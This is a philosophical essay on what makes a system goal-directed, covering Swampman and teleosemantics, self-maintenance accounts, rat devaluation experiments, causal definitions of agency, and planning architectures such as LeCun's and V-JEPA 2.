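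Demski at first said that his theory would let Swampman's thoughts have meaning. James Diacoumis, a reader, objected that nothing had optimised those thoughts. Demski responds in *Teleosemantics & Swampman* by distinguishing two senses of "optimised". A thing is historically optimised if a past process, such as evolution or a person's choices, made it suit a purpose. It is structurally optimised if assuming that it suits a purpose is a good way to predict its features, wherever they came from. When Swampman first appears, his eyes are not historically optimised for anything, but they are structurally optimised for seeing, because we could predict a great deal about them by assuming that they suit that purpose.

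### "1+1=2" in a cloud of gas

The atoms in a gas constantly rearrange themselves, so given enough gas and time, some will briefly spell out "1+1=2". This pattern seems to mean nothing, which is what follows if meaning requires historical optimisation. But if structural optimisation is enough, the pattern is a true statement of arithmetic.

Someone who prefers the structural version might say that the gas isn't structurally optimised either, since anyone who expected gases to contain messages would predict them very badly. Demski doubts that this works, because the expectation does very well for this patch of gas at this moment, and we need to be able to judge things individually. He adds, though, that perhaps we should consider an object in its context after all. He ends up treating the matter as a choice between structural optimisation, which allows Swampman to have thoughts but also counts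 the gas as optimised, and historical optimisation, which excludes both.

Demski also tries to give Swampman a relevant history, suggesting half seriously that whoever invents the thought experiment does the optimising. One commenter supports this by pointing out that most English-speaking humans made by chance would report nonsensical memories, so choosing a coherent one is a kind of selection. But this explains only why philosophers discuss that Swampman and not another. Their choice had no effect on him, and if lightning really created a Swampman, nobody would have chosen him.

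Demski's better suggestion is that Swampman's brain will start to correct his thoughts as soon as he looks around, whereas the gas disperses at once. A similar point applies to any selection theory that counts learning, because after a few days some of Swampman's habits will have survived because of their results. The strange conclusion that he has no goals then applies only to his early life, though it is still odd to say that his first walk to the fridge has no goal when a later one does.

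Diacoumis offers a way to exclude the gas without appealing to history. He proposes that a state has content if it now plays the right role between a producer and a consumer, as the frog's signal does, even if selection shaped neither of them. No mechanism in the gas produces the pattern as a signal or uses it. If an astronomer reads the pattern, the content is in her mind. But Swampman has all the same producers and consumers as Davidson.

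Diacoumis admits that several consumers might then fit the same state. Suppose Swampman sees a glass of water, and the resulting state in his brain moves his hand, makes him swallow and lays down a memory. He will reach the glass only if it is where it appears to be, but the memory may be useful even if the glass has since moved. Unlike a selection theorist, Diacoumis can't ask which of these uses explains why such states exist. He also needs to say what counts as success for any one consumer. Papineau's account of the frog's signal began with the function of the tongue mechanism, and anyone who does without history has to derive that function from present facts.

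### Norms from staying alive

One possible source is how a living body keeps itself going. Unlike a rock, a body lasts only because it keeps taking in energy and rebuilding its own parts. Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, say that the heart's function is to pump because the liver, the lungs and the other organs depend on its pumping, and it depends on them. Since these are facts about the body now, Swampman's heart has the function of pumping from its first beat and can fail to perform it.

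Their work belongs to enactivism, a tradition that ties the mind to the activity of an embodied creature that maintains itself. They draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas and on the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who called this self-production autopoiesis. Other writers combine this idea with natural selection. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) holds that organisms have goals because their survival is precarious, and that selection directed them at survival, growth and reproduction.

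Barandiaran and Rama extend the account from organs to behaviour. A habit maintains itself because each use strengthens the nerves and muscles that make the next use likely. They compare a single habit to a parasite, but many interdependent habits together form a behavioural identity, and the agent's highest goal is to maintain that identity.

They also see that if a goal were whatever state a system settles into, the ultimate goal of every animal would be to die. To avoid this, they list what goal-directed behaviour requires from beginning to end:

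1. *Initiation.* The behaviour comes to depend on the goal. A woman who finds a 50-euro note in the street was not walking there in order to find it, but she bends down in order to pick it up.
2. *Modulatory execution.* The agent can compensate for disturbances, such as wind, and switch to another method if something blocks the way.
3. *Termination.* After succeeding, the agent moves on to something that fits its other goals. After failing, it tries again in a way that takes account of the failure, or gives up and turns to another goal. Endless repetition of the same movement does not count.

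The third requirement, which goes beyond plasticity and persistence, helps with the case of the cat at the empty mousehole. The cat will eventually leave and hunt elsewhere, even though no mouse ever appears.

Barandiaran and Rama apply the list to a mistake that babies make at between about eight and twelve months. An experimenter hides a toy in place A several times, and the baby finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it in place B while the baby watches, but after a few seconds' delay the baby reaches for A. On their analysis, the error is that the habit of reaching for A is no longer coordinated with the baby's looking, which is often directed at B. But someone could describe the same conflict as a successful reach for A accompanied by a misplaced glance. To show that the baby wanted the toy, Barandiaran and Rama rely on what happens next. Babies look at the adults more after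 a failed search, and psychologists have told Barandiaran and Rama that some babies then try B, although the two found little published research on this.

That is reasonable evidence of a goal, but the evidence is how the baby would respond to failure, not the fact that it maintains itself. A delivery robot could set out for an address, steer around potholes, take another street when one was closed, and return an undeliverable parcel before going on to the next house. It would seem to meet everything on the list. Barandiaran and Rama would exclude it because its successes and failures make no difference to any organisation that the robot itself maintains. The argument for requiring self-maintenance therefore needs support other than the list.

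### Information that matters to survival

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, turn the connection between meaning and survival into a quantity. They ask how much worse a system would do at staying in existence if we scrambled the correlations between it and its surroundings. The value of its information is

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled),

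where V, the viability, is the system's negative entropy at the end of some chosen period. Entropy is high when the system might be in any of a great many states. Living things must keep it low, because only about one in 2⁴⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ of the possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms is a living bacterium.

If we swap rocks between fields, they last just as long, so their information has almost no value. Although a hurricane needs a constant flow of energy, if we move it to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air, it will be about as strong an hour later. But if we move a bird that has hidden food for the winter to a strange forest, its memories of where the food is become useless and it is more likely to starve.

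Not all of a system's information matters in this way. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's model, an agent stands in the middle of five places in a row, and food is equally likely to be in any of them. The agent knows where the food is, which amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But it can eat anything within one step, so it has no need to distinguish the three middle places. The information it needs is only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in between:

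⅕ log₂ 5 + ⅗ log₂(5/3) + ⅕ log₂ 5 ≈ 1.37 bits.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this part of the information semantic, and the rest is meaningless to the agent.

The measure doesn't depend on how the system came about, and it deals well with the cases that divided Demski's two versions. By this measure, Swampman has meaningful information, because he will soon die if we scramble the visual information he gets about food and water. The gas that spells "1+1=2" has none, because it will disperse just as quickly whatever we do to its correlations with its surroundings.

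Kolchinsky and Wolpert's account depends partly on the observer. They acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function, the boundary of the system, the period and the starting probabilities. They reply that viability is less arbitrary than a goal chosen for one occasion, because almost any goal requires a system to survive, and that it may be possible to derive these choices from the physics. Negative entropy is also an imperfect viability function. A human being and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a man who turned into a rhinoceros might count as having maintained himself.

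### Adding anticipation

A flame keeps itself going for a while, but few people would call it an agent. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) argues that agency takes more than self-maintenance. On its account, a system is autonomous if it regenerates the parts and processes that its own organisation depends on. It is goal-directed if that organisation also steers it toward conditions in which it can continue. It becomes an agent only when it anticipates, adjusting how it interacts with its surroundings to suit something that hasn't happened yet. An organism that only recovers after each disturbance could therefore have goals without being an agent.

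A system's organisation must produce, maintain and revise whatever does the anticipating. It is not enough that the system contains a predictor or that an observer can predict it. López-Díaz and Gershenson propose testing this by damaging a part that seems essential to see whether the system restores or replaces it without outside help, then disrupting the anticipatory part to see whether the system adapts less well. These are better tests than asking whether a system seems alive. But a chess program fails them because it can't rebuild its predictor, and it isn't clear why that should bear on whether it is trying to win.

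### Goals that do not serve survival

A woman knows that her child is in the burning house on the left and runs in. If we scrambled her knowledge, she might run into the safe house on the right and live. On Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition, her knowledge has negative value. They give the same verdict on a mutant bacterium that senses where food is and swims away from it, and they treat negative value as a form of misrepresentation. But it is hard to find a mistake in either the woman's belief or her action, since she was right about where her child was and acted on that knowledge to save the child.

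Barandiaran and Rama can accommodate this case more easily, because they say an agent maintains an identity as well as a body. Perhaps the woman could not leave her child and still be the person she is. But if she dies, her habits end with her. They could reply that her family is part of what she maintains. A similar reply is plausible for a bee that dies defending its hive, but less plausible for someone who drowns trying to rescue a stranger.

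The appeal to identity may also explain too much. In one of their examples, a guest at a party looks for ginger ale in the fridge, the pantry, a shop and finally a café, because he identifies with the habit of drinking it from a particular kind of glass. If a person's identity consists of his habits, almost anything he does habitually, including smoking, will help to maintain it.

A defender might say instead that self-maintenance explains why a creature has goals at all, but not what each goal is. Selection theorists give a similar answer about contraception, that a desire can have evolved because it led to children without being a desire for children. The answer is sensible, but selection theories also say which effect a desire is for. If contributing to survival doesn't settle that, the self-maintenance account needs another way to do so. It may be a better account of what is good for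 a creature than of what the creature is trying to do, since a smoker tries to get cigarettes even though they do nothing for his survival.

### Machines that do not maintain themselves

Barandiaran and Rama say that designers and users assign an artifact's goal from outside, and that failing to reach it typically has no consequences for the artifact. López-Díaz and Gershenson make a similar point about thermostats. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) extends the point to AI systems. It contrasts an oak, which grows and feeds itself by its own nature, with a bed, which is for sleeping on only because people make and use it that way. On this view, an AI system's objectives are likewise external to it, although its silicon conducts electricity by nature.

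The comparison with a bed confuses where a goal comes from with whether the machine has it. A bed does nothing different when nobody can sleep on it, but a chess program that loses its queen looks for another way to win, regardless of who gave it the aim of winning.

Dependence on others doesn't settle whether a system's goals are its own either. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention the artificial pancreas, a device that measures a patient's blood sugar and delivers insulin. A woman who would die without one depends on the engineers who make it, but her desires are still her own.

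Suppose, too, that the owner of several chess programs starts to delete any that lose. Information about the board now helps a program stay in existence, so that information becomes meaningful by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, although the program and its choice of moves are the same as before. If the program is trying to win after the new policy, it was surely trying to win before. A robot that found its own power and repaired its own parts would come closer to meeting the enactivists' conditions, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow that a robot could in principle be an autonomous agent. But it might not play chess any better, or want to win any more, than a machine whose owner plugs it in.

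### What each view secures

Defining goals by past optimisation makes them independent of any interpreter, because what happened doesn't depend on which description people find useful. Demski worries that it also makes every goal derived, since people built the algorithm that trained a language model and evolution built the people. But natural selection has no intentions for an owl's goals to derive from, so those goals can be underived even though selection explains them. A trained machine's goals may still be derived, because people usually choose what to train it for.

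Structural optimisation, by contrast, ignores a system's origins, so Swampman can have goals without a maker. But it attributes a goal when a hypothesis about purpose predicts well, so these goals are independent of an interpreter only to the extent that Dennett's patterns are. Diacoumis wants goals to be more independent than that, and present producers and consumers would make them so if there were a fact about which consumer counts.

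Self-maintenance is the clearest case of an underived goal, because an organism can keep itself alive without anyone wanting it to. Whether the goal is also interpreter-independent depends on whether nature or the scientist determines what counts as the system continuing. The self-maintenance account has the most trouble with final goals, which are wanted for their own sake. In Barandiaran and Rama's hierarchy, each goal is a means to the one above it, and only the maintenance of the whole is not a means to anything else. This implies that a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake ultimately wants it as a way of remaining himself. Selection theories can at least allow a creature to want water for its own sake, whatever the reason evolution favoured that desire.

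## Acting because of a represented outcome

On a stricter view of goals, a system has a goal only if it represents an outcome and acts because of that representation. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, define goals this way, as "representations of future states an agent is motivated to realize". For example, a father may say that he spends his evenings going over fractions with his daughter because he wants her to pass her exam and thinks the practice will help. On this view, his explanation doesn't need to mention his survival, his identity or his ancestors.

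This view can readily explain goals that are never reached. A cat can wait at an empty mousehole because something in the cat represents a mouse, and the representation exists even if the mouse doesn't. But the view assumes that states can be about things, so its defenders still need a theory of content, such as teleosemantics, to explain why the cat's state is about a mouse and not a bird. To that theory they add an account of how such a state must affect behaviour for the cat to have a goal.

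### A belief and a desire

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a test of this kind for animals in a 1990 article, *The intentionality of animal action*. By their criteria, an action is goal-directed only if it depends on both:

1. a belief that the action causes a certain outcome, and
2. a desire for that outcome.

The belief and the desire must also combine rationally to produce the action. If a nervous tennis player double faults because he expects to, he has a belief about what his serve will do but no desire for that result.

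We can't usually tell whether an animal meets these criteria by watching it in its normal surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson (1995) point out in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* that evolution has fitted behaviour to those surroundings, so it will look rational there even if no belief or desire produces it. Sunflowers, for example, turn toward the light without having either. The difference should appear when an experimenter changes the value of the outcome or whether the action still produces it.

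### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson tested the second criterion in a 1981 experiment, described in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005). Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Some of the rats then ate pellets and received injections of lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several pairings, they ate fewer pellets. A comparison group received the pellets and injections at separate times. Both groups could then press the lever again, though it no longer delivered anything. The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than the comparison group.

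No pellets arrived during the test, so pressing the lever never gave these rats anything unpleasant. They had learned separately that the lever produced pellets and that pellets were unpleasant, and their behaviour reflected both facts. If the food had only strengthened a tendency to press whenever the lever was in view, the illness should not have changed how much they pressed.

In Robert Rescorla's version of the experiment, rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for a sucrose solution. He then paired one of the two foods with illness. When the rats could choose between the lever and the chain, they less often chose the one that had produced that food. Their behavior during training could not have shown whether they wanted these particular foods or just something to eat. The later choice is some evidence that they wanted the particular foods,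 because wanting just something to eat doesn't explain why they reduced one action more than the other.

### Tasting it again

A rat can still desire something it would no longer enjoy. Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats to press a lever for sucrose solution in a single session, then made them ill once. In a later test, the rats worked less for sucrose only if they had tasted it again in the meantime. Balleine and Dickinson concluded that the illness had made sucrose unpleasant to the rats, but that the rats had to taste it to find this out. Similarly, a man may order a dish he used to love and discover at the first mouthful that he no longer likes it.

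Rescorla's rats, however, changed their behaviour without tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that how close each action was to the food explained the difference. In their first experiment, 16 thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. Eight rats received the injection immediately afterwards and eight six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sucrose. In a 30-minute test without sucrose the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the rats injected later, but performed the first action just as often.

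In a second experiment, all 16 rats received the injection immediately. The next day, with the lever and chain out of reach, eight drank sucrose again and eight drank water. The rats that drank sucrose again then performed the first action less than the others, but the two groups performed the second action about equally often.

One explanation is that signs of food directly encourage whatever an animal does just before eating, and that illness removes this encouragement at once. An action further from the food depends instead on the value the animal has learned to give the food, so it would be better evidence of a goal. If this value has to be learned, negative results need careful interpretation. Heyes and Dickinson mention that a change from hunger to thirst alters how hard rats work for sucrose solution or food pellets only if the rats have previously consumed them while thirsty. An experimenter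 who didn't know this might conclude that the rats had no desire for either.

### Cutting the link between lever and food

Testing the first criterion requires an experiment that makes the action useless but leaves the food just as attractive. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes such an experiment, called contingency degradation. An animal learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then provides the same food whether or not the animal presses. The animal presses less, which suggests that it had learned what pressing did and has revised that belief.

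Devaluation alone is not enough to establish a goal, because an animal can respond to an outcome's value without being sensitive to whether its action produces that outcome. In *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory*, rats given the drug MK-801 still responded to changes in the value of the food, but they seemed less sensitive to whether their action produced it. Signs of food may have attracted them directly, without any belief about the action.

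In a stricter test, the action prevents the outcome. A pigeon in one such experiment had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenter then arranged for each peck to cancel the food. The bird gradually stopped pecking because the signal no longer came before food. Food then followed the signal again, and the bird went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

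The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff had suggested that an animal might still believe that approaching food gets it food if the approach sometimes succeeds, as it did about 30 percent of the time for chicks in another experiment. Heyes and Dickinson reply that this can't explain why the pigeon started pecking again after it had got food by not pecking, which should have weakened any belief that pecking helped.

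### Habit

Some rats keep pressing a lever for pellets they would now refuse to eat. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes this as a habit, a response that the situation triggers without the animal having the outcome in mind. The same lever press can be a goal-directed action in one rat and a habit in another.

Practice often turns actions into habits, but whether a habit forms doesn't depend only on the number of repetitions. When rats can press a lever freely for long periods, a habit can form after about 360 food rewards. Bouton and colleagues let rats earn food only during a 30-second tone. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewards, these rats still pressed less once the experimenters had made the pellets unappealing. In another experiment, pressing became a habit when every tone brought food but remained goal-directed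 when only half did. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once the result is predictable.

Dickinson had proposed in 1985 that a well-practised rat presses so steadily that it rarely finds out what happens when it presses less, and so loses track of the connection between pressing and food. Neither this explanation nor the previous one easily accounts for the results in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, where devaluation had no effect on rats after two or eight training sessions, reduced pressing after 16, and again had no effect after 31. Rats can therefore fail the test without long practice.

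A change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can make a habitual action goal-directed again. Bouton infers that habit learning suppresses the animal's knowledge of the outcome without erasing it.

### Would it act differently if the world worked differently?

Zachary Kenton and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, give a causal definition of an agent in *Discovering agents*. An agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Their example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse goes where it steps with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. Its chance of getting the cheese if it steps right is

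(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70,

and its chance if it steps left is 0.30. Now suppose that the ice gets worse, so that the mouse goes where it steps only a quarter of the time. The two chances change places, and a mouse that knew about the ice would step left.

Changing how the ice works is like changing what a rat's lever does, and moving the cheese is like changing which lever is worth pressing. Kenton and colleagues record the results in a graph that has the usual arrows, from the mouse's step to its position and from its position to the cheese, and also a node for the rule behind each variable. An arrow runs from the ice's rule to the mouse's rule for choosing if changing the first changes the second.

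The graph can also help separate final goals from means. If the mouse's chance of getting the cheese no longer depended on where it stood, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, because it cares about its position only as a way to get the cheese. MEG, the measure based on how well a goal predicts behaviour, cannot be used to distinguish them.

The definition also doesn't count the marble in the bowl as an agent, because the marble would keep rolling down even if a conveyor lifted it back to the rim every time it reached the bottom. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent either, since the rock would not change if the pipe were wider.

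A thermostat is a more instructive case. Its graph at any moment is

strip temperature → switch → heater output → room temperature.

Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room when it is on. When the strip cools to 19°C, the heater comes on. The room then cools to 18°C, so the heater stays on and the room keeps getting colder. The rewiring changed the heater's rule but not the switch's, so the causal diagram has no arrow from the heater's rule to the switch's rule.

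The result is different if we include the designer. If she knew about the new heater, she would build a switch that turned it on when the room was too warm.

| System | Switch's rule if the heater warms | Switch's rule if the heater cools |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat alone | on below 19.5°C | on below 19.5°C |
| Thermostat and designer | on below 19.5°C | on above 20.5°C |

Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat isn't an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that creates it is. They reach a similar conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Training in a changed environment would produce a different policy, but a policy that no longer learns will generally behave as before.

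Even a clever mouse won't adapt to a change it doesn't know about, so Kenton and colleagues allow the mouse to learn about the ice over repeated trials. This makes their definition broader than Heyes and Dickinson's criteria. A rat that presses a lever out of habit would presumably stop after the lever had delivered enough unpleasant pellets. Under the broader definition, it would then count as an agent that adapts to the value of its food, although it had failed the test of working out what to do before any of those pellets arrived.

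### Machines that search forward

Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, the least demanding kind. They learn actions that bring no immediate reward but make later rewards possible. An image classifier also learns, but its output for one picture normally doesn't affect which picture it receives next.

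Butlin makes a stronger claim about systems that search forward through a model of their environment. He argues that they can act for reasons, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Such a system represents what is likely to follow from each action and how valuable the resulting states would be.
2. Given the system's goals, these are facts that count in favour of some actions over others.
3. The system chooses an action because it represents these facts.
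4. To choose an action in this way is to act for a reason.

A two-stage choice shows how acting because of a represented outcome differs from repeating what has worked. Suppose a left-hand lever usually opens a red room and a right-hand lever usually opens a blue one. A rat presses the left lever but ends up in the blue room, where it finds food. If it simply repeats whatever came before food, it will press left again. If it has a model of which lever leads where, it will press right, because that lever is more likely to lead back to the blue room. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) treats this sensitivity to how actions lead to later states as evidence that people and animals plan by simulating outcomes.

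It also uses this picture to criticise the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that an agent first settles on an end and then works out the means. In a simulation, the agent compares whole routes, including where they lead, and so chooses the end and the means at once. If that is right, a system can act because of a represented outcome without fixing on a single outcome in advance. A system may also represent many outcomes that it never tries to bring about.

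Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, objects that Butlin has described only goal-directed control, of the kind that devaluation experiments detect. When a woman reaches for a cup, her brain may calculate the results of possible arm movements in a way she can't notice or reflect on, and those calculations don't seem to be her reasons for anything. Dung suggests that a system acts for reasons of its own if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them, but he leaves open whether a simpler system might do so. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, thinks it might, arguing that an animal can have reasons for action that are tied to one context, even if it lacks full conceptual abilities.

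Dung's example shows that a calculation can belong to part of a system without giving the whole system a reason, but not that having a goal requires reflection. A rat that stops working for sucrose it has come to dislike seems to have wanted the sucrose, whether or not it can think about why. Butlin's second step is more questionable, because it assumes that the system already has goals. A high number attached to a state counts in favour of reaching it only if the number plays the role of a desire.

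### A table that copies a planner

A hypothetical robot delivers parcels in a building with 30 doors, any of which may be open or shut. It has a map, notes which doors are shut and searches for a route. An engineer records in a table what the robot does in every situation. A second robot, using the table instead of a map, makes exactly the same deliveries.

If the table covers only the usual arrangement of doors, we can tell the robots apart by locking a door, just as we could tell the two chess programs apart by giving them an unfamiliar position. But a robot whose table covered every arrangement would pass any test that varied only the doors. That table would need 2³⁰ entries, or more than a billion, for each combination of starting point and destination.

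On the stricter view, the second robot still has no goal of its own, because no state in it represents the parcel's arrival and guides its choices. The planner represented that outcome, which explains the table's entries much as the designer's aims explain the thermostat's switch. The planner also has what Flint calls retargetability, whereas the second robot needs the engineer to write new entries if the parcel should go to a room its table doesn't cover. Dennett would reject the conclusion that the second robot has no goal of its own, as he would for the chess programs.

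### Skill without a goal in mind

The opposite worry is that the stricter view denies goals to people who plainly have them. A practised typist doesn't think about each letter, and a driver may change gear dozens of times on a trip without thinking about it. If having a goal required consciously thinking of the outcome, both would have few goals in an ordinary day.

But neither of Heyes and Dickinson's criteria mentions consciousness. The typist would stop if she learned that nobody needed the letter, and the driver would do something else if he knew the clutch had failed. Their actions depend on what they want and what they think the actions will achieve, even if they are thinking about something else at the time. The finer movements may still be habits. In the models that *Plans, Planning, and Intention* discusses, an agent can treat a practised set of movements, such as those for picking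 up a drink, as a single option and choose it for its result.

In other cases, the habit takes over completely. A man sets out for the shops on his day off, turns left at the roundabout as he does every morning, and finds himself outside his office. He had no desire to go there, and for part of the journey his desire to go shopping did not affect where he drove. Selection theorists can say that the habit's function was to get him to work, since that is why he kept it. Defenders of the stricter view can agree about the habit and still deny that the man was trying to get to work.

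## How a system that predicts and evaluates separately chooses, and where its goal lies

The man who drove to his office on his day off used neither his knowledge of where the shops were nor his wish to go there. Some engineers want to build machines in which the two work together, where a planner picks each action using a predictor and an evaluator. On the stricter view of goals, such a machine is a promising candidate for having one. It is less clear whether the goal would belong to one of its parts or only to the whole machine.

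### LeCun's architecture

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, set out a well-known design of this kind in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Its predictor is a world model, which fills in what the sensors miss and estimates what would follow from a series of actions. Its evaluator is a cost module, which gives each state a number that LeCun compares to discomfort, so lower is better. The planner, which LeCun calls the actor, uses both of them to choose:

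1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. The actor proposes a series of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that those actions would lead to.
4. The cost module scores each predicted state, and the scores are summed.
5. The actor changes the actions to lower the total, repeating steps 3 and 4 as often as necessary.
6. The machine carries out the first action or two, looks at the result and starts again.

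Engineers have long controlled machinery in much this way. LeCun's machine differs in that it learns its world model and part of its cost function. Because the cycle is slow, the machine can also train a policy to copy the actions the cycle produces. It can then act on the policy without predicting or scoring anything, so it could form habits much as a rat does.

The cost module has a fixed part and a learned part. Designers build in the intrinsic cost, which might rise when a robot overheats, runs low on power or sees a person in pain. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) adds breaking a hard-coded rule of behaviour to the examples. The critic is the learned part, and it estimates how much intrinsic cost will follow from a given state. Suppose a robot turns into a long corridor with little charge left, and its battery dies ten minutes later. The robot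 stored a record of both moments, so it can adjust the critic to reduce

(intrinsic cost at the later moment − critic's estimate at the earlier moment)².

After enough experiences like this, the critic rates entering the corridor on a low battery as very bad, so the planner no longer has to predict ten minutes ahead to detect the problem.

The total cost of a state s is a weighted sum of fixed terms, IC, and learned terms, TC:

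C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s).

A further module, the configurator, sets the weights u and v to suit the task. If it gives a large weight to a learned term that measures whether a nut is on its screw, the robot has the subgoal of getting the nut onto the screw. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, to stop the machine from drifting into bad behaviour. He also warns that elaborate adjustments to the weights of the fixed terms could make the machine's basic drives hard to control. He leaves open how the configurator would learn to break a big task into subgoals. This is a large gap, because much of what the machine was trying to do at any moment would depend on how the configurator did this.

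### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposes a similar division of labour in the human brain. His *Two subsystems* (revised 2026) distinguishes a learning subsystem from a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the brain and includes the cortex. Its outputs are useless at first and improve with experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes largely determine how it works.

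Each subsystem needs its own way of processing sensory input. A mouse runs when a dark shape expands above it because a circuit in its brainstem connects that sight to running away. Genes could not have built this reaction into the visual cortex, since they cannot specify in advance which cells there will learn to respond to dark shapes. For the same reason, the steering subsystem has no direct access to concepts such as debt or soy sauce. Byrnes therefore distinguishes innate drives from explicit goals, such as wanting to get out of debt, which depend on learned concepts as well as innate drives.

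In his model, part of the learning subsystem generates thoughts, including plans. Other learned circuits assess each thought by predicting how the steering subsystem will react, for instance by triggering salivation or signalling that things are going well. The steering subsystem combines these predictions with its own information about things like pain and hunger, and sends back a signal. If the signal is favourable, the thought persists and may control the muscles. If not, another thought replaces it.

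Suppose a man tries an unfamiliar cake and it is far better than he expected. The steering subsystem reacts strongly to the taste, and the mismatch corrects the circuits that had predicted a milder reaction. From then on, the thought of eating that cake gets a high score, and so does a plan to order one. He was not born with a drive for this particular cake. If he is nauseous when he phones to order one for next week, the plan may feel unappealing even though he knows he will be well by then. The nausea would have changed his evaluation of the plan without changing his prediction about next week.

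Byrnes does not present the model as the consensus among neuroscientists. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he treats LeCun's design as related to his own model, with the intrinsic cost taking the place of innate drives.

### Planning toward a picture

Researchers at Meta have built a simpler system of this kind, described in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025). They first trained a network on more than a million hours of video to predict hidden parts of each clip. The network turns an image into an embedding, a large array of numbers that describes the scene. They then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm to estimate how a given movement of the arm would change the embedding. The training used no rewards and no labels showing what each movement was for or whether it had worked.

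To give the arm a task, a user supplies a photograph of the desired result. The score for a series of actions is

E = Σ |predicted embedding − embedding of the photograph|,

where the sum runs over all the numbers in the array and lower is better. The planner samples 800 possible actions, keeps the best, samples again near those, and does this ten times before the arm moves. In two laboratories that the system had never seen, the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 percent of trials, and a box in 65 percent.

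For those trials, the users had to supply three photographs showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The arm worked toward the first picture for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four. It switched pictures on schedule, so after a failed grasp it would presumably have moved its empty gripper toward the destination.

The evaluator here is very simple, with no drives and no learned standard of what is good. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) describes a planner of the same kind, which "only compares imagined embeddings with the embedding of a goal".

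Later systems need less help from the user. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of many sizes and gave each a single picture of the final state. With the largest predictor, a real arm grasped an object in 67 percent of trials, lifted it in 50 percent, and picked it up and put it in the right place in 27 percent. In *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026), a planner that scored differently completed 85 of 100 trials from a picture and 94 of 100 from a typed instruction. That planner's arm stops when the score for doing nothing levels off, and in the typed trials a human judge agreed with its decision 92 times out of 100. Barandiaran and Rama made ending an action appropriately one of their requirements for goal-directed behaviour, and this arm comes closer to meeting it than one that changes pictures on a timer.

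### The charger and the parcel

A small example shows how prediction and evaluation combine in a choice. A robot can do one of two things. Action A takes it to its charger with probability 0.8, and otherwise it gets blocked on the way. Action B delivers a parcel with probability 0.5, and otherwise nothing happens. The robot's evaluator gives 5 to reaching the charger, 10 to delivering the parcel, −5 to being blocked and 0 to nothing happening. Higher is better this time. The planner multiplies each score by its probability and adds up the results:

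A = (0.8 × 5) + (0.2 × −5) = 3

B = (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5

The robot therefore tries to deliver the parcel. There are several ways to make it go to the charger instead.

| Change | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | B |
| Swap the charger and parcel scores | 7 | 2.5 | A |
| Cut B's chance of success to 0.2 | 3 | 2 | A |
| Cut the parcel's score to 4 | 3 | 2 | A |

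Someone who sees only that the robot has gone to the charger can't tell whether it now values the parcel less or predicts that the route is less likely to work. The last two rows give the same two totals, so seeing the totals wouldn't help either.

Observing the robot in more situations does help distinguish a change in its predictions from a change in its scores. Suppose the robot learns of another route that delivers the parcel with probability 0.4. If it has only lost confidence in the first route, the new one is worth 4 and the robot sets out with the parcel. If the parcel's score has dropped to 4, the new route is worth 1.6 and the robot still goes to the charger.

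The robots also respond differently to evidence about the original route. A robot that had lost confidence returns to B as soon as it puts the chance of success above 0.3. The robot whose parcel score is 4 needs a chance above 0.75. The robot with swapped scores will not return even if it becomes certain of success, because B can never be worth more than 5 to it and A is worth 7. It would return only if it learned something bad about the way to the charger.

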